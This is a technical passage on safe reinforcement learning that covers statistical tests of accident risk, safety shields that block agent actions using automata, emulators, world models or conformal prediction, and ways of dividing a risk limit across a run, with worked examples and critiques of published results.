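When accidents should be very rare, there is a cheaper test: run the policy m times and accept it only if every run is safe. If the true risk is r or more, the probability of m safe runs is at most (1 − r)^m. To support a risk below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs

0.99^m ≤ 0.05, and hence m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1.

So 299 safe runs are enough. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 safe runs for the same conclusion, because it must hold for every value of v, including values near 0.5, where the results vary most. At 95% confidence, the required number of safe runs is roughly 3 divided by the risk limit. A limit of 10% requires 29 runs, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

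By this standard, 30 safe runs from randomly chosen starts would only support the claim that the risk is below about 9.5%. The Atari result establishes a risk of zero for its 30 start states, but it does not bound the risk for a wider set because the researchers did not choose those states at random.

The 299-run test, which allows no accidents, rejects many good policies. A policy with a risk of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a policy with a risk of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. A tester who expects an occasional accident can plan a larger test that allows one. If at most one of 473 runs ends in an accident, the tester can again conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%.

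The tester must choose the rule before seeing the results. Suppose a policy has a risk of exactly 1%, and its developers repeat the 299-run test after every failure. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so the policy has about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Extending a failed test until the results look good similarly raises the chance of passing.

### The margin before declaring a state safe

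State s satisfies Δ-bounded safety if v is at least 1 − Δ. The tester knows only v̂, which could be too high by almost ε. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore accept the state only if

v̂ ≥ 1 − Δ + ε.

If the estimate is within ε of the truth, then v ≥ v̂ − ε ≥ 1 − Δ, so the state really is safe enough. A tester can also subtract the margin, or use none:

| Accept if v̂ is at least | Mistake avoided with probability at least 1 − δ | Mistake that remains possible |
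|---|---|---|
| 1 − Δ + ε | Accepting a state that exceeds the risk limit | Rejecting a state with v between 1 − Δ and 1 − Δ + 2ε |
| 1 − Δ | Neither | Both, if v is within ε of 1 − Δ |
| 1 − Δ − ε | Rejecting a state that meets the risk limit | Accepting a state with v between 1 − Δ − 2ε and 1 − Δ |

The uncertain range is 2ε wide because the margin moves the threshold by ε, and the estimate can be wrong by another ε. Goodall and Belardinelli mention only the half of the range next to the limit, where a wrong rejection is most likely. They choose the strict rule, which makes sense if an accident is worse than an unnecessary interruption.

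For the robot with two routes, let n = 3 and Δ = 0.03. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the tester draws 26,492 paths and accepts an estimate of at least 0.98. The long route has v = 0.99, so it passes with probability at least 99%. The short route has v = 0.95 and fails with at least the same probability. If the tester draws only 1,060 paths, ε rises to 0.05 and the threshold to 1.02, so no policy can pass. Under the strict rule, ε can't be larger than Δ, so small risk limits need large samples.

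A margin ε close to the limit Δ makes the test much stricter than the limit alone would. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli used Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09 and 512 sampled paths. Their threshold was therefore 0.99, so at most five of the 512 paths could be unsafe. A state with a true risk of 2%, a fifth of the limit, would fail this test about 94% of the time.

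### Which start states a sample covers

If every sampled path begins in s, the result applies only to s. Such sampling tests condition (c) at s.

If the tester instead draws each start state from the start distribution μ, the share of safe paths estimates the average in condition (g). That average barely constrains the risk from rare start states, and the sample may not include them. If a start state occurs in 0.1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that none of 299 runs begins there.

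To test condition (f), which limits the risk from every start state, the tester needs a separate sample for each one. The chance of a mistake then grows with the number of samples. The union bound says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With K start states, the tester can therefore allow each estimate a failure probability of δ/K, and all K estimates are accurate together with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Each state then needs

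m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

paths. For 30 start states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,740 paths per state and 52,200 in total. For a million states, it is 3,823 paths per state, which is still modest, but the total is about 3.8 billion. In a continuous state space the method breaks down altogether unless the tester can show that nearby states have similar risks.

An agent that repeats the test during a run has to account for the test's errors in the same way. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli let δ_t be the probability that the guarantee at step t fails because of sampling, and subtract the sum of all δ_t from the confidence in the guarantee for the run. Over a hundred tests with δ_t = 0.01, the sum is 1, which leaves no guarantee. With δ_t = 0.0001, the sum is 0.01, and at ε = 0.05 each test needs 1,981 paths instead of 1,060. The agent must draw new paths for each test, since an old sample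 may have influenced which state the agent is in now.

### Sampling from a learned model

Doing thousands of real runs may be too slow or dangerous. An agent also can't try out 1,060 futures from its current state in the real world before choosing an action. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore learn a model of the environment from past experience and sample paths from the model.

This adds a second source of error. Let w be the probability of staying safe in the learned model, and let ŵ be the estimate from m sampled paths. Then

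|ŵ − v| ≤ |ŵ − w| + |w − v|.

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the model error. Goodall and Belardinelli allow ε/2 for each. Replacing ε with ε/2 in the earlier formula gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²,

which is four times as many paths as before. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the tester needs 4,239. These paths come from a computer, so their number is usually a minor problem compared with the model error.

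To limit the model error, we need to compare the true and learned distributions over next states. Their total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the next state is safe with probability 0.8 in reality and 0.9 in the model, the differences are 0.1 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", so the distance is 0.1.

Suppose this distance is at most α in every state under the policy. We can run the real system and the model side by side from s, linking their random draws so that they agree as often as possible. As long as both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − α. The probability that they separate within n steps is therefore at most nα. Until they separate, their paths are identical, so

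|w − v| ≤ nα.

To keep the model error below ε/2, the one-step error must satisfy α ≤ ε/(2n).

The theorem in the 2023 paper has a weaker condition, α ≤ ε/n, and its constants depend on how one defines the distance. If α bounds the full sum of absolute differences, the total variation distance is at most α/2, and the condition gives the required ε/2. But the paper's appendix defines the distance as half the sum. The proof then applies a bound for the half sum to a full sum, which loses a factor of 2.

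A one-step example shows that the factor of 2 matters. Let ε = 0.1 and n = 1, and let the probability of safety be 0.8 under the true model and 0.9 under the learned one. The half sum is 0.1, so the learned model meets the condition α ≤ ε/n. Estimates from it scatter around 0.9, so about half of them are above 0.9 and therefore wrong by more than 0.1, however many paths the tester draws. Under the condition α ≤ ε/(2n), the learned probability could be at most 0.85, which leaves 0.05 for the sampling error.

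Another gap in the proof is that it bounds the difference in safety by comparing how often the two systems visit each state on average over n steps. Suppose every run of a system passes through an unsafe state exactly once in 100 steps, and a model of it visits a safe state at that step instead. The average distributions differ by only 0.01, but the system stays safe with probability 0 and the model with probability 1. The side-by-side argument avoids this problem because it compares whole paths, so the theorem holds with α ≤ ε/(2n).

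The 2024 extension to continuous environments has the right constant. In it, Goodall and Belardinelli measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and require it to be at most ε²/(2n²). Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half this divergence, which is at most ε/(2n). In *RECREG*, the bound on the total variation distance is again ε′/H*, where H* is the horizon, ε′ is the allowed error, and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This limits the model error to ε′ when a program calculates the risk in the learned model exactly. If the program estimates the risk by sampling, the sampling error is added to the model error.

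These conditions are hard to meet. The Atari experiments in the 2023 paper used a look-ahead of 30 steps. With ε = 0.09 and half of it reserved for model error, the one-step error would have to be at most 0.0015 in every state. Reserving half of ε also raises δ for 512 sampled paths to about 0.25, compared with about 0.0005 if the model were perfect and all of ε were available for sampling error.

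In a small model, a tester can count how often each action leads to each next state. For a given state, the 2023 paper by Goodall and Belardinelli requires each action that the policy takes with more than a negligible probability to have been tried at least

|S|² ln(2|A||S|/δ) / α²

times, where |A| is the number of actions. In a grid world with four possible next states, |S| can be replaced by 4. With four actions, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.0015, that is about 57 million trials of each action in a single state. *RECREG* improves the dependence on the number of states from |S|² to |S|, apart from the logarithm, but the number of trials still grows with the square of the horizon.

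For Atari, a neural network learns the model from images, and counting is impossible. Training the network reduces an upper bound on the one-step error, but this doesn't show that the error is small enough in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that accuracy may be needed only in states that matter for safety. That is a reasonable hope, but a tester would still have to identify those states and measure the error there.

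### Risk estimates from recorded runs of a household agent

Software agents that run on language models raise the same problem, since nobody has a transition table for them. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) estimate the risk from recorded runs. They test their method on two systems, an agent that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to carry out household tasks in a simulator and the driving system Apollo.

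They first reduce each situation to a list of true or false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". They count the transitions between these simplified states in 30 recorded runs per task and build a Markov chain from the counts. For the household agent, they add 1 to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, so that a transition that never occurred in the runs does not get probability zero. If the agent has left a state 30 times and there are four possible next states, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%.

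During a new run, PRISM calculates the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The estimates are informative, since warnings cut unsafe outcomes by about two thirds while the agent still completed most of the tasks it had completed before. In the driving tests, false alarms depended heavily on the threshold θ. On recorded drives without any violation, the monitor raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, but raised them in 75% of cases at θ = 0.5 and in all cases at θ = 0.7.

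The probabilities are given to two decimal places, but they are much less precise than that. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and Wei calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 for these values. With 30 runs, counting the safe ones would give an error margin of about 0.25. Wang and Wei illustrate the monitor with an estimated safety probability of 0.86 and a threshold of 0.9, a difference that 30 runs can't reliably detect. They say they chose a small number of runs to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the model.

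The household figures are higher because Wang and Wei require a stronger guarantee there, one that covers many properties at once. That guarantee depends on how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow over a run. For driving, they can grow by a factor of between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same simplified state in more than 99.9% of steps and the rare transitions determine the outcome. Wang and Wei therefore guarantee only the property that the monitor checks in the driving case.

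More runs would not correct a poor choice of states. Hoeffding's inequality works for any agent whose runs are independent, but a Markov chain built from recorded transitions also requires the simplified state to contain everything relevant to the future. In one of Wang and Wei's examples, the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, and the state records only whether the time limit has passed. If the limit is ten minutes, an agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the monitor assigns them the same risk.

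## Blocking actions by looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Testing can reveal safety violations in a trained policy, and a shield can prevent some of them without retraining. The shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces those that would break the specification. The earliest shields for reinforcement learning looked ahead over an unlimited number of steps. Later ones look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can be used in much larger systems, but they can also fail in new ways.

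### The classical shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before the agent starts to learn. They need one automaton for the safety rule and another, an abstraction of the environment, that describes what can happen after each action. The abstraction has no probabilities and may be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do.

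Combining the two automata gives a game. In each round, the environment chooses any label that the abstraction permits, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. A program can solve the game as follows:

1. Start with all game states in which the rule is still intact.
2. Remove a state if the environment can choose a label after which every action leads out of the set.
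3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in this region.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and consumption removes between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The automaton encodes the rule that the level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because consumption could remove 3 litres before the valve may open again. The three-second horizon follows from solving the game, which has 602 states, so nobody had to choose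 it.

The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses, or it can correct the choice afterwards. In the second case, the agent may rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked allowed action. Correcting choices also works for an agent that has finished training. However, an agent trained with its choices corrected may never learn to avoid the forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place.

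Alshiekh and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **Correctness:** no run breaks the rule, and the shield always leaves at least one action available.
- **Minimal interference:** the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could reduce to zero.

Both depend on the abstraction. If the real environment does something that the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. With a correct abstraction, the shield can also speed up learning. In a driving simulation, the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

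This shield ignores probabilities, so it is too strict for the robot with two routes. "Short" can lead to the belt, and "long" can lead through the corridor to u, so the winning region contains only the goal. No action is acceptable in s0, although the long route succeeds 99% of the time.

### Searching ahead in an emulator

Atari games lack a convenient abstraction, but they run in an emulator that a program can stop, copy and restart. The bounded-prescience shield of Giacobbe and Kroening uses the emulator to look H steps ahead. Before each action, it does the following:

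1. It simulates what the agent would do over the next H steps.
2. If every state on this path is safe, it carries out the agent's action.
3. If not, it returns to the current state and searches other sequences of actions. It then picks the action the agent prefers most among those that begin a safe path.
4. If no action begins a safe path, it lets the agent's original choice go ahead.

The shielded agent satisfies the bounded policy-level condition (e), which requires an action that begins a safe path whenever one exists.

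The search can require a lot of computation. The console has 18 actions, so a bound of 5 allows up to 18^5, or about 1.9 million, paths. In most states, however, the agent's own path is safe and the shield has to simulate only that one. The shield also saves time by storing unsafe paths from one step to the next.

Giacobbe and Kroening tested the shield with a bound of 5 on the DQN and IQN agents, using the same 30 start states. Without retraining, both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties, including the rule against overheating the gun in Assault. They also satisfied some harder properties that they had previously satisfied only in most runs. Average rewards rose only marginally, which may explain why training for reward had not removed the violations.

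The shield made no difference for many other properties. DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and IQN violated 21. For a property such as Bowling:no-hit, the shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead, and there can be up to 10^125 paths of just 100 steps.

The method suits a deterministic emulator, where the simulation shows exactly what will happen, rather than a system with random outcomes, where it shows only what might happen. Suppose the robot with two routes prefers "short", and the shield simulates each action once, for three transitions. In 95% of cases the simulated robot reaches the goal, so the shield accepts "short". In most of the remaining cases it switches to "long". The overall risk falls only from 0.05 to 0.048, because the simulated outcome is independent of the real one. Searching all possible paths would be no better,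 since condition (e) always accepts "short".

If the randomness comes from the emulator's own software, the shield can copy the random number generator's state along with the game's, which makes the simulation exact again. This is impossible with a physical robot, so the shield has to estimate probabilities.

### Sampling futures from a learned model

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli introduced approximate model-based shielding, which replaces the emulator with a world model. A world model is a neural network that condenses past images and actions into an internal state and predicts what will follow, including rewards and safety violations. They used an existing one, DreamerV3.

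The agent has two policies, both trained inside the world model. The task policy maximises reward. The backup policy ignores reward and minimises the expected discounted cost of violations. At each step in the real environment:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates m possible futures that begin with this action and continue with the task policy.
3. If the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where ε is the margin for estimation errors, the agent carries out the action.
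4. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

The shield checks whether the current state satisfies Δ-bounded safety under the task policy. This check can be too strict because it assumes that the task policy will stay in control, when the backup policy could still step in later. A failed check also does not show whether the backup policy will do better. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) note that safety then depends on the backup policy having converged. No backup policy can help if the robot is already at b1.

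In the 2023 experiments, each agent played five Atari games for ten million steps per game. The table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
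| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield also had fewer violations in all five games than a Lagrangian method, which trains the agent with an adjustable penalty for violations. In two of the games, the Lagrangian method had more violations than the agent with no safety measures.

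Each method had only one run per game, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In Enduro, two other unshielded agents, IQN and Rainbow, had fewer violations than the shielded one. The totals cover all of training, including the early period when the world model and backup policy had learned little and the shield could offer few guarantees, so they don't show how safe the agents were at the end.

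Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the good scores to the games themselves, where safe play also earns reward. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks, safety and reward often conflict because the quickest route to a goal may cross a hazard. The original method's results varied widely on these tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the task policy kept heading for the hazard and the backup policy kept taking over to brake.

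To reduce this conflict, they also penalised the task policy for expected violations during training. The next table compares the results of this version of the shield with those of the Lagrangian method, each averaged over five runs.

| Task | Violations, shield | Violations, Lagrangian | Return, shield | Return, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.32 | 19.15 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.64 | 15.78 |
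| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.87 | 11.23 |

The shield reduced violations by 43% to 63% but lowered the return, by up to a third in PointGoal2. When training on PointGoal1 ran ten times as long, the return with the simple penalty fell to 16.60. Two other, more elaborate penalties were more stable, reaching returns of 19.45 and 18.66, close to the Lagrangian method's 19.74. The first weakens the learning signal from actions that would be dangerous even with the backup policy in control, and the second weakens it for simulated futures that contain a violation.

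### A short horizon can block the safer route

A shield can make an agent less safe even if it calculates every probability exactly. Suppose the robot's shield allows an action only if the risk of an accident within the next two transitions is at most Δ = 0.005.

| First action | Risk within n = 2 | Decision | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0 | allowed | 0.05 |
| long | 0.01 | blocked | 0.01 |

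The accident on the belt lies one step beyond the horizon, so the shield would force a robot that had learned to take the long route to take the short one instead. This would make an accident five times as likely.

A good backup policy solves only part of the problem. If the task policy proposes "long", the shield rejects it, but a backup policy trained to minimise risk over the whole run can still choose "long". If the task policy proposes "short", the shield accepts it and the backup policy is not used.

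If the robot then lands on b1, the shield detects that an accident within two transitions is certain and would have to block "go", the only action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) calls a state "stuck" if it is not itself unsafe but the shield allows no action there. They construct examples in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

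Some earlier shields avoid stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available, so they always allow at least one action. At b1 such a shield would allow "go", and the robot would reach u two steps later. When a shield with a fixed risk limit gets stuck, this at least signals that something has gone wrong, which is useful if the system can stop or call a human operator.

### Looking past the horizon

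The simplest remedy is a longer horizon. With n = 3 the shield detects the accident on the belt. It then blocks both routes if Δ = 0.005, but allows only "long" if Δ = 0.03. A belt with k positions requires a horizon of k + 1, so the designer needs to know how many steps a danger can take to appear. A longer horizon also makes an exhaustive search require much more computation and lets a learned model's errors accumulate over more steps.

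A longer horizon also does not improve the general guarantee. Scarbro and colleagues consider a shield that allows an action only if its risk within the look-ahead, with the best possible choices afterwards, is at most λ. If the run starts in a state with an allowed action and never reaches a stuck state, the risk over n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

This bound does not depend on the length of the look-ahead. For any length, an allowed action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ, so the agent survives each step with probability at least 1 − λ. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the risk equals the bound when the agent has only one action and that action causes an accident with probability λ at every step. The robot on the belt is not a counterexample, because b1 is a stuck state when the horizon is two transitions, and the theorem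 therefore does not apply.

#### Safety critics

Goodall and Belardinelli want to check 30 steps ahead but simulate only 15, to limit the accumulation of errors. They use neural networks called safety critics to estimate the expected discounted cost of violations after the last simulated state. This works well for the belt. When a shield simulates two transitions, the robot reaches b2 in 5% of futures. An accurate critic assigns b2 the full cost of an accident, so the shield counts these futures as unsafe.

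Critics are less reliable when the outcome beyond the simulation is uncertain. Let C be the cost of a violation and γ the discount factor. The shield classifies a future as safe up to step T if its total discounted cost is below γ^(T−1) × C. This test is correct for a fully simulated future, because a violation at or before step T would cost at least that much. But a critic estimates an average over many possible continuations.

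For example, if γ = 0.99 and T = 30, the threshold is about 0.75C. Suppose every simulated future is safe but ends in a state from which an accident follows at the next step with probability 0.7. An accurate critic gives this state a value of 0.7C, which is below the threshold. The shield therefore counts every future as safe and estimates the probability of safety as 1, although the true probability is 0.3. If the shield averaged the critic's values instead of comparing each with a threshold, the estimate would include this risk.

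#### A safe place to end

Another remedy is to require that the agent can reach a set of states where it can stay safe permanently. For the robot, this set contains only the goal. The table gives the probability of reaching the goal safely within n transitions.

| First action | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| long | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With Δ = 0.03, a shield that uses these values blocks both actions at n = 1, because the long route needs more time. From n = 2 onwards it allows only "long". A horizon that is too short now makes the shield too strict rather than too permissive.

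*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies this idea to systems with continuous states. The designer must supply a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region in which this controller can keep the system indefinitely despite disturbances. The shield accepts an action only if, with high probability, the backup controller could then return the system to the invariant set within N steps without leaving the safe region. The simulated futures continue with the backup controller, which would have to rescue the system, rather than with the task policy as in approximate model-based shielding.

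If the run starts in the invariant set, the agent always has a recovery plan that the shield has already checked, and it can carry out this plan when the shield rejects a new action. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks allowed at the individual steps. N does not affect this guarantee, but with a small N the agent has less time to recover, so the shield blocks more actions.

To check an action, the shield uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. It represents the uncertainty at each future step by an ellipsoid. Every ellipsoid must lie inside the safe region, and the last must also lie inside the invariant set.

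Goodall's method makes the ellipsoids slightly too small. It takes their size z from the one-dimensional normal distribution, but the true state falls outside a two-dimensional ellipsoid of that size with probability exp(−z²/2). For an intended risk of 0.00001 per step, this probability is about 0.00011, or eleven times as high. Larger ellipsoids would correct the error but make the shield stricter.

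Shielded agents committed some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data, but had none at the end of training in any of the ten test environments. In seven environments, the shielded agent achieved the highest or joint-highest return among the methods with no violations. Two of these competing methods had the advantage of knowing the exact dynamics and running without noise.

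The shield can also intervene so often that the agent does nothing useful. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned the full reward of 1,000 for not falling but nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small invariant set. Finding large invariant sets for complex robots is an open problem.

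### When the state is only estimated

The exact shields described so far rely on the agent knowing its current state. A robot with a camera has to infer its position from images and may get it wrong.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues track the set of states the agent could be in, given its past observations and actions. They call this set the belief support. It is winning if a single policy that sees only the observations can keep the agent safe whichever of these states it is in. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could result is also winning.

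Computing the shield requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the shield stays safe even when the model includes transitions that never occur in reality, though it may block more actions than necessary. Carr and colleagues mainly study rules without a time limit, but they note that similar shields can be computed for a finite horizon. In their experiments, agents that had access to the belief support but no shield still took unsafe actions, sometimes even after training.

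Listing every image that a camera could produce in each state is often impossible. Scarbro and colleagues avoid this by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a neural network's single guess into a set of possible states. They use separate images with known states to determine how large these sets must be. For a new image from the same distribution, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α.

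The shield first calculates which actions are allowed in each state, assuming perfect perception. It then permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the predicted set. For example, if one possible state allows "left" and "straight" and the other allows "straight" and "right", the shield permits only "straight". If one state allows only "left" and the other only "right", the agent has no permitted action.

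This rule can accept an action that the belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues would block. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. In both, "forward" leads to a junction, but only a left turn is safe at one junction and only a right turn at the other. The rule accepts "forward" because, in each corridor considered separately, a robot with perfect perception would know which way to turn. If the junctions also look identical, the actual robot cannot tell which turn is safe when it arrives. The belief-support shield would block "forward" if the robot could wait in the corridor instead.

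Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated robot representing an aircraft on a taxiway. The model has 15 safe states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings. The robot can go straight, left or right, and it executes each command correctly with probability 0.9. The shield looks five steps ahead. For runs of up to 30 steps, they used PRISM to calculate the probabilities that the robot leaves the safe range, gets stuck or completes the run. The baseline used the network's single most likely prediction and a shield designed for perfect perception.

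The predicted sets generally reduced the probability of failure. At a confidence level of 95%, the robot also completed more runs than the baseline, because it rarely got stuck. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs, so failures fell at these levels partly because runs ended early. A stricter risk limit also produced more stuck states. The baseline could never get stuck, since every individual state had at least one allowed action.

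PRISM cannot process the camera images, so the researchers replaced the network with a table of how often each true state led to each predicted set. Their model draws a new set independently at every step, so it would not capture a mistake that repeats many times in a row, as could happen with a dirty lens.

The confidence level applies to one image, not to a whole run. If the predicted set misses the true state in 5% of images, independently at each step, the probability of at least one miss in 30 steps is 79%. With a miss rate of 0.5%, it is 14%. A miss does not always cause an accident, because the action may still be safe in the true state.

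Even the guarantee for a single image may not hold while the shield is in use. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated the sets on images from randomly chosen positions, but a shielded robot visits some positions far more often than others. If the network is less accurate at the frequently visited positions, the true state will be missing from more than a fraction α of the sets. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but have not yet proved that this yields a safety guarantee for either a single action or a whole run.

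## Dividing a risk limit among the steps of a run

A shield can check every action correctly and still let the risk of the whole run grow far beyond the limit. Suppose an agent has an accident with probability 0.01 at each step, and its shield requires a risk of at most 0.1 over the next 10 steps. The risk in that window is

1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096,

so the check passes every time. Over 100 steps the risk is

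1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634.

After 50 safe steps, the agent faces the same 9.6% risk as at the start. The check leaves out the 39.5% chance of an accident in the first 50 steps.

How much the checks guarantee depends on what the shield assumes about later actions. A run of 100 steps contains 10 windows. If the shield calculates the risk of the policy the agent actually follows, the agent survives each window with probability at least 0.9, so the risk over the run is at most 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.651. If the shield assumes safer actions than the agent will take, only the weaker bound of Scarbro and colleagues holds, which for this run is 1 − 0.9^100, or almost 1.

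To keep 100 steps within a total risk of 0.1, the designer could lower the limit for each window to 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.0105. This works only under the more favourable assumption, and only if the designer knows how long the run will last.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

A fixed limit is awkward in states where every action is dangerous. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare an action's risk with the least risk possible in the same state. Let val(a) be the lowest probability of a violation if the agent takes action a and then makes the best possible choices. Let opt be the smallest of these values in the current state. Their δ-shield allows a if

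δ × val(a) ≤ opt.

For δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and for δ = 0 it allows every action. For values in between, it allows an action whose risk is at most 1/δ times the least possible risk. For the robot with two routes, the whole-run risks are 0.05 for "short" and 0.01 for "long", so the shield blocks "short" if δ is above 0.2. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action to take. The shield stores the values in a table, so the designer can change δ during a run without a new calculation.

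The rule is very strict where some action has no risk, because opt is then 0 and any δ above zero blocks every action with even a tiny risk.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse where forklifts can collide. They learned the behaviour of the ghosts and the other forklifts from observations in small layouts. The dots in Pac-Man affect the score but not the danger, so the safety model leaves them out. For one maze, this reduces the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12. Even that is too large to check at once, so they looked only 10 steps ahead and calculated the risk from each ghost separately.

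The table shows averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These improvements are large, but they do not set a limit on the risk of a run. A Pac-Man game ends only when the player collects every dot or a ghost catches him. With one ghost, the shielded player was still caught in 16% of games, and with four ghosts he won almost none. Jansen and colleagues explain that several ghosts can encircle the player, which a 10-step horizon does not reveal in time. They also loosened the shield whenever the player stopped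 making progress, so the results do not measure the effect of one fixed δ.

### Two acceptable choices with an unacceptable total

A longer horizon would not close the gap. Jansen and colleagues point out that val(a) assumes the best choices afterwards, and that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. Heck and colleagues give an example with two decisions and a limit of 0.2 on the whole run:

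| State | Action | Probability of an accident | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | risky | 0.1 | s1 |
| s0 | careful | 0 | s1 |
| s1 | risky | 0.1 | s2 |
| s1 | careful | 0 | s2 |
| s2 | the only action | 0.1 | safe end |

An agent that makes the careful choice twice has a total risk of 0.1, because it cannot avoid the danger in s2. One risky choice raises the total to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is within the limit, but two raise it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds the limit.

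In both s0 and s1, the δ-shield compares 0.19 for the risky action with 0.1 for the careful one. If δ is at most 0.526, the shield allows the risky action in both states, and the total risk can exceed the limit. If δ is higher, it blocks the risky action in both, although the agent could safely take it once. No value of δ allows exactly one risky choice, because the shield's decision in s1 does not depend on what the agent did in s0.

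The excess grows with more decisions of the same kind. In a chain of ten, a shield with δ = 0.5 would compare 0.19 with 0.1 at each decision and allow every risky action. The total risk would be 1 − 0.9^11 = 0.686.

Heck and colleagues also tested δ-shields on four models: a corridor, a battery-powered device and two drone deliveries. In each model some policy has no risk, so the original rule allowed no risky action, whatever the value of δ. An additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, can allow risky actions. Across three agents and three risk limits per model, this version exceeded the limit in 12 of 36 cases. For the battery-powered device, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 47.9%, and the additive shield allowed all its actions even under a limit of 1%.

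Jansen and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, which allows an action only if its risk, assuming the worst possible choices afterwards, is below a fixed threshold. This limits the risk of the run, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action. In Heck and colleagues' example, the worst-case risk of the careful action in s0 is 0.19, so a threshold of 0.15 would block both actions there.

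### A budget for each step

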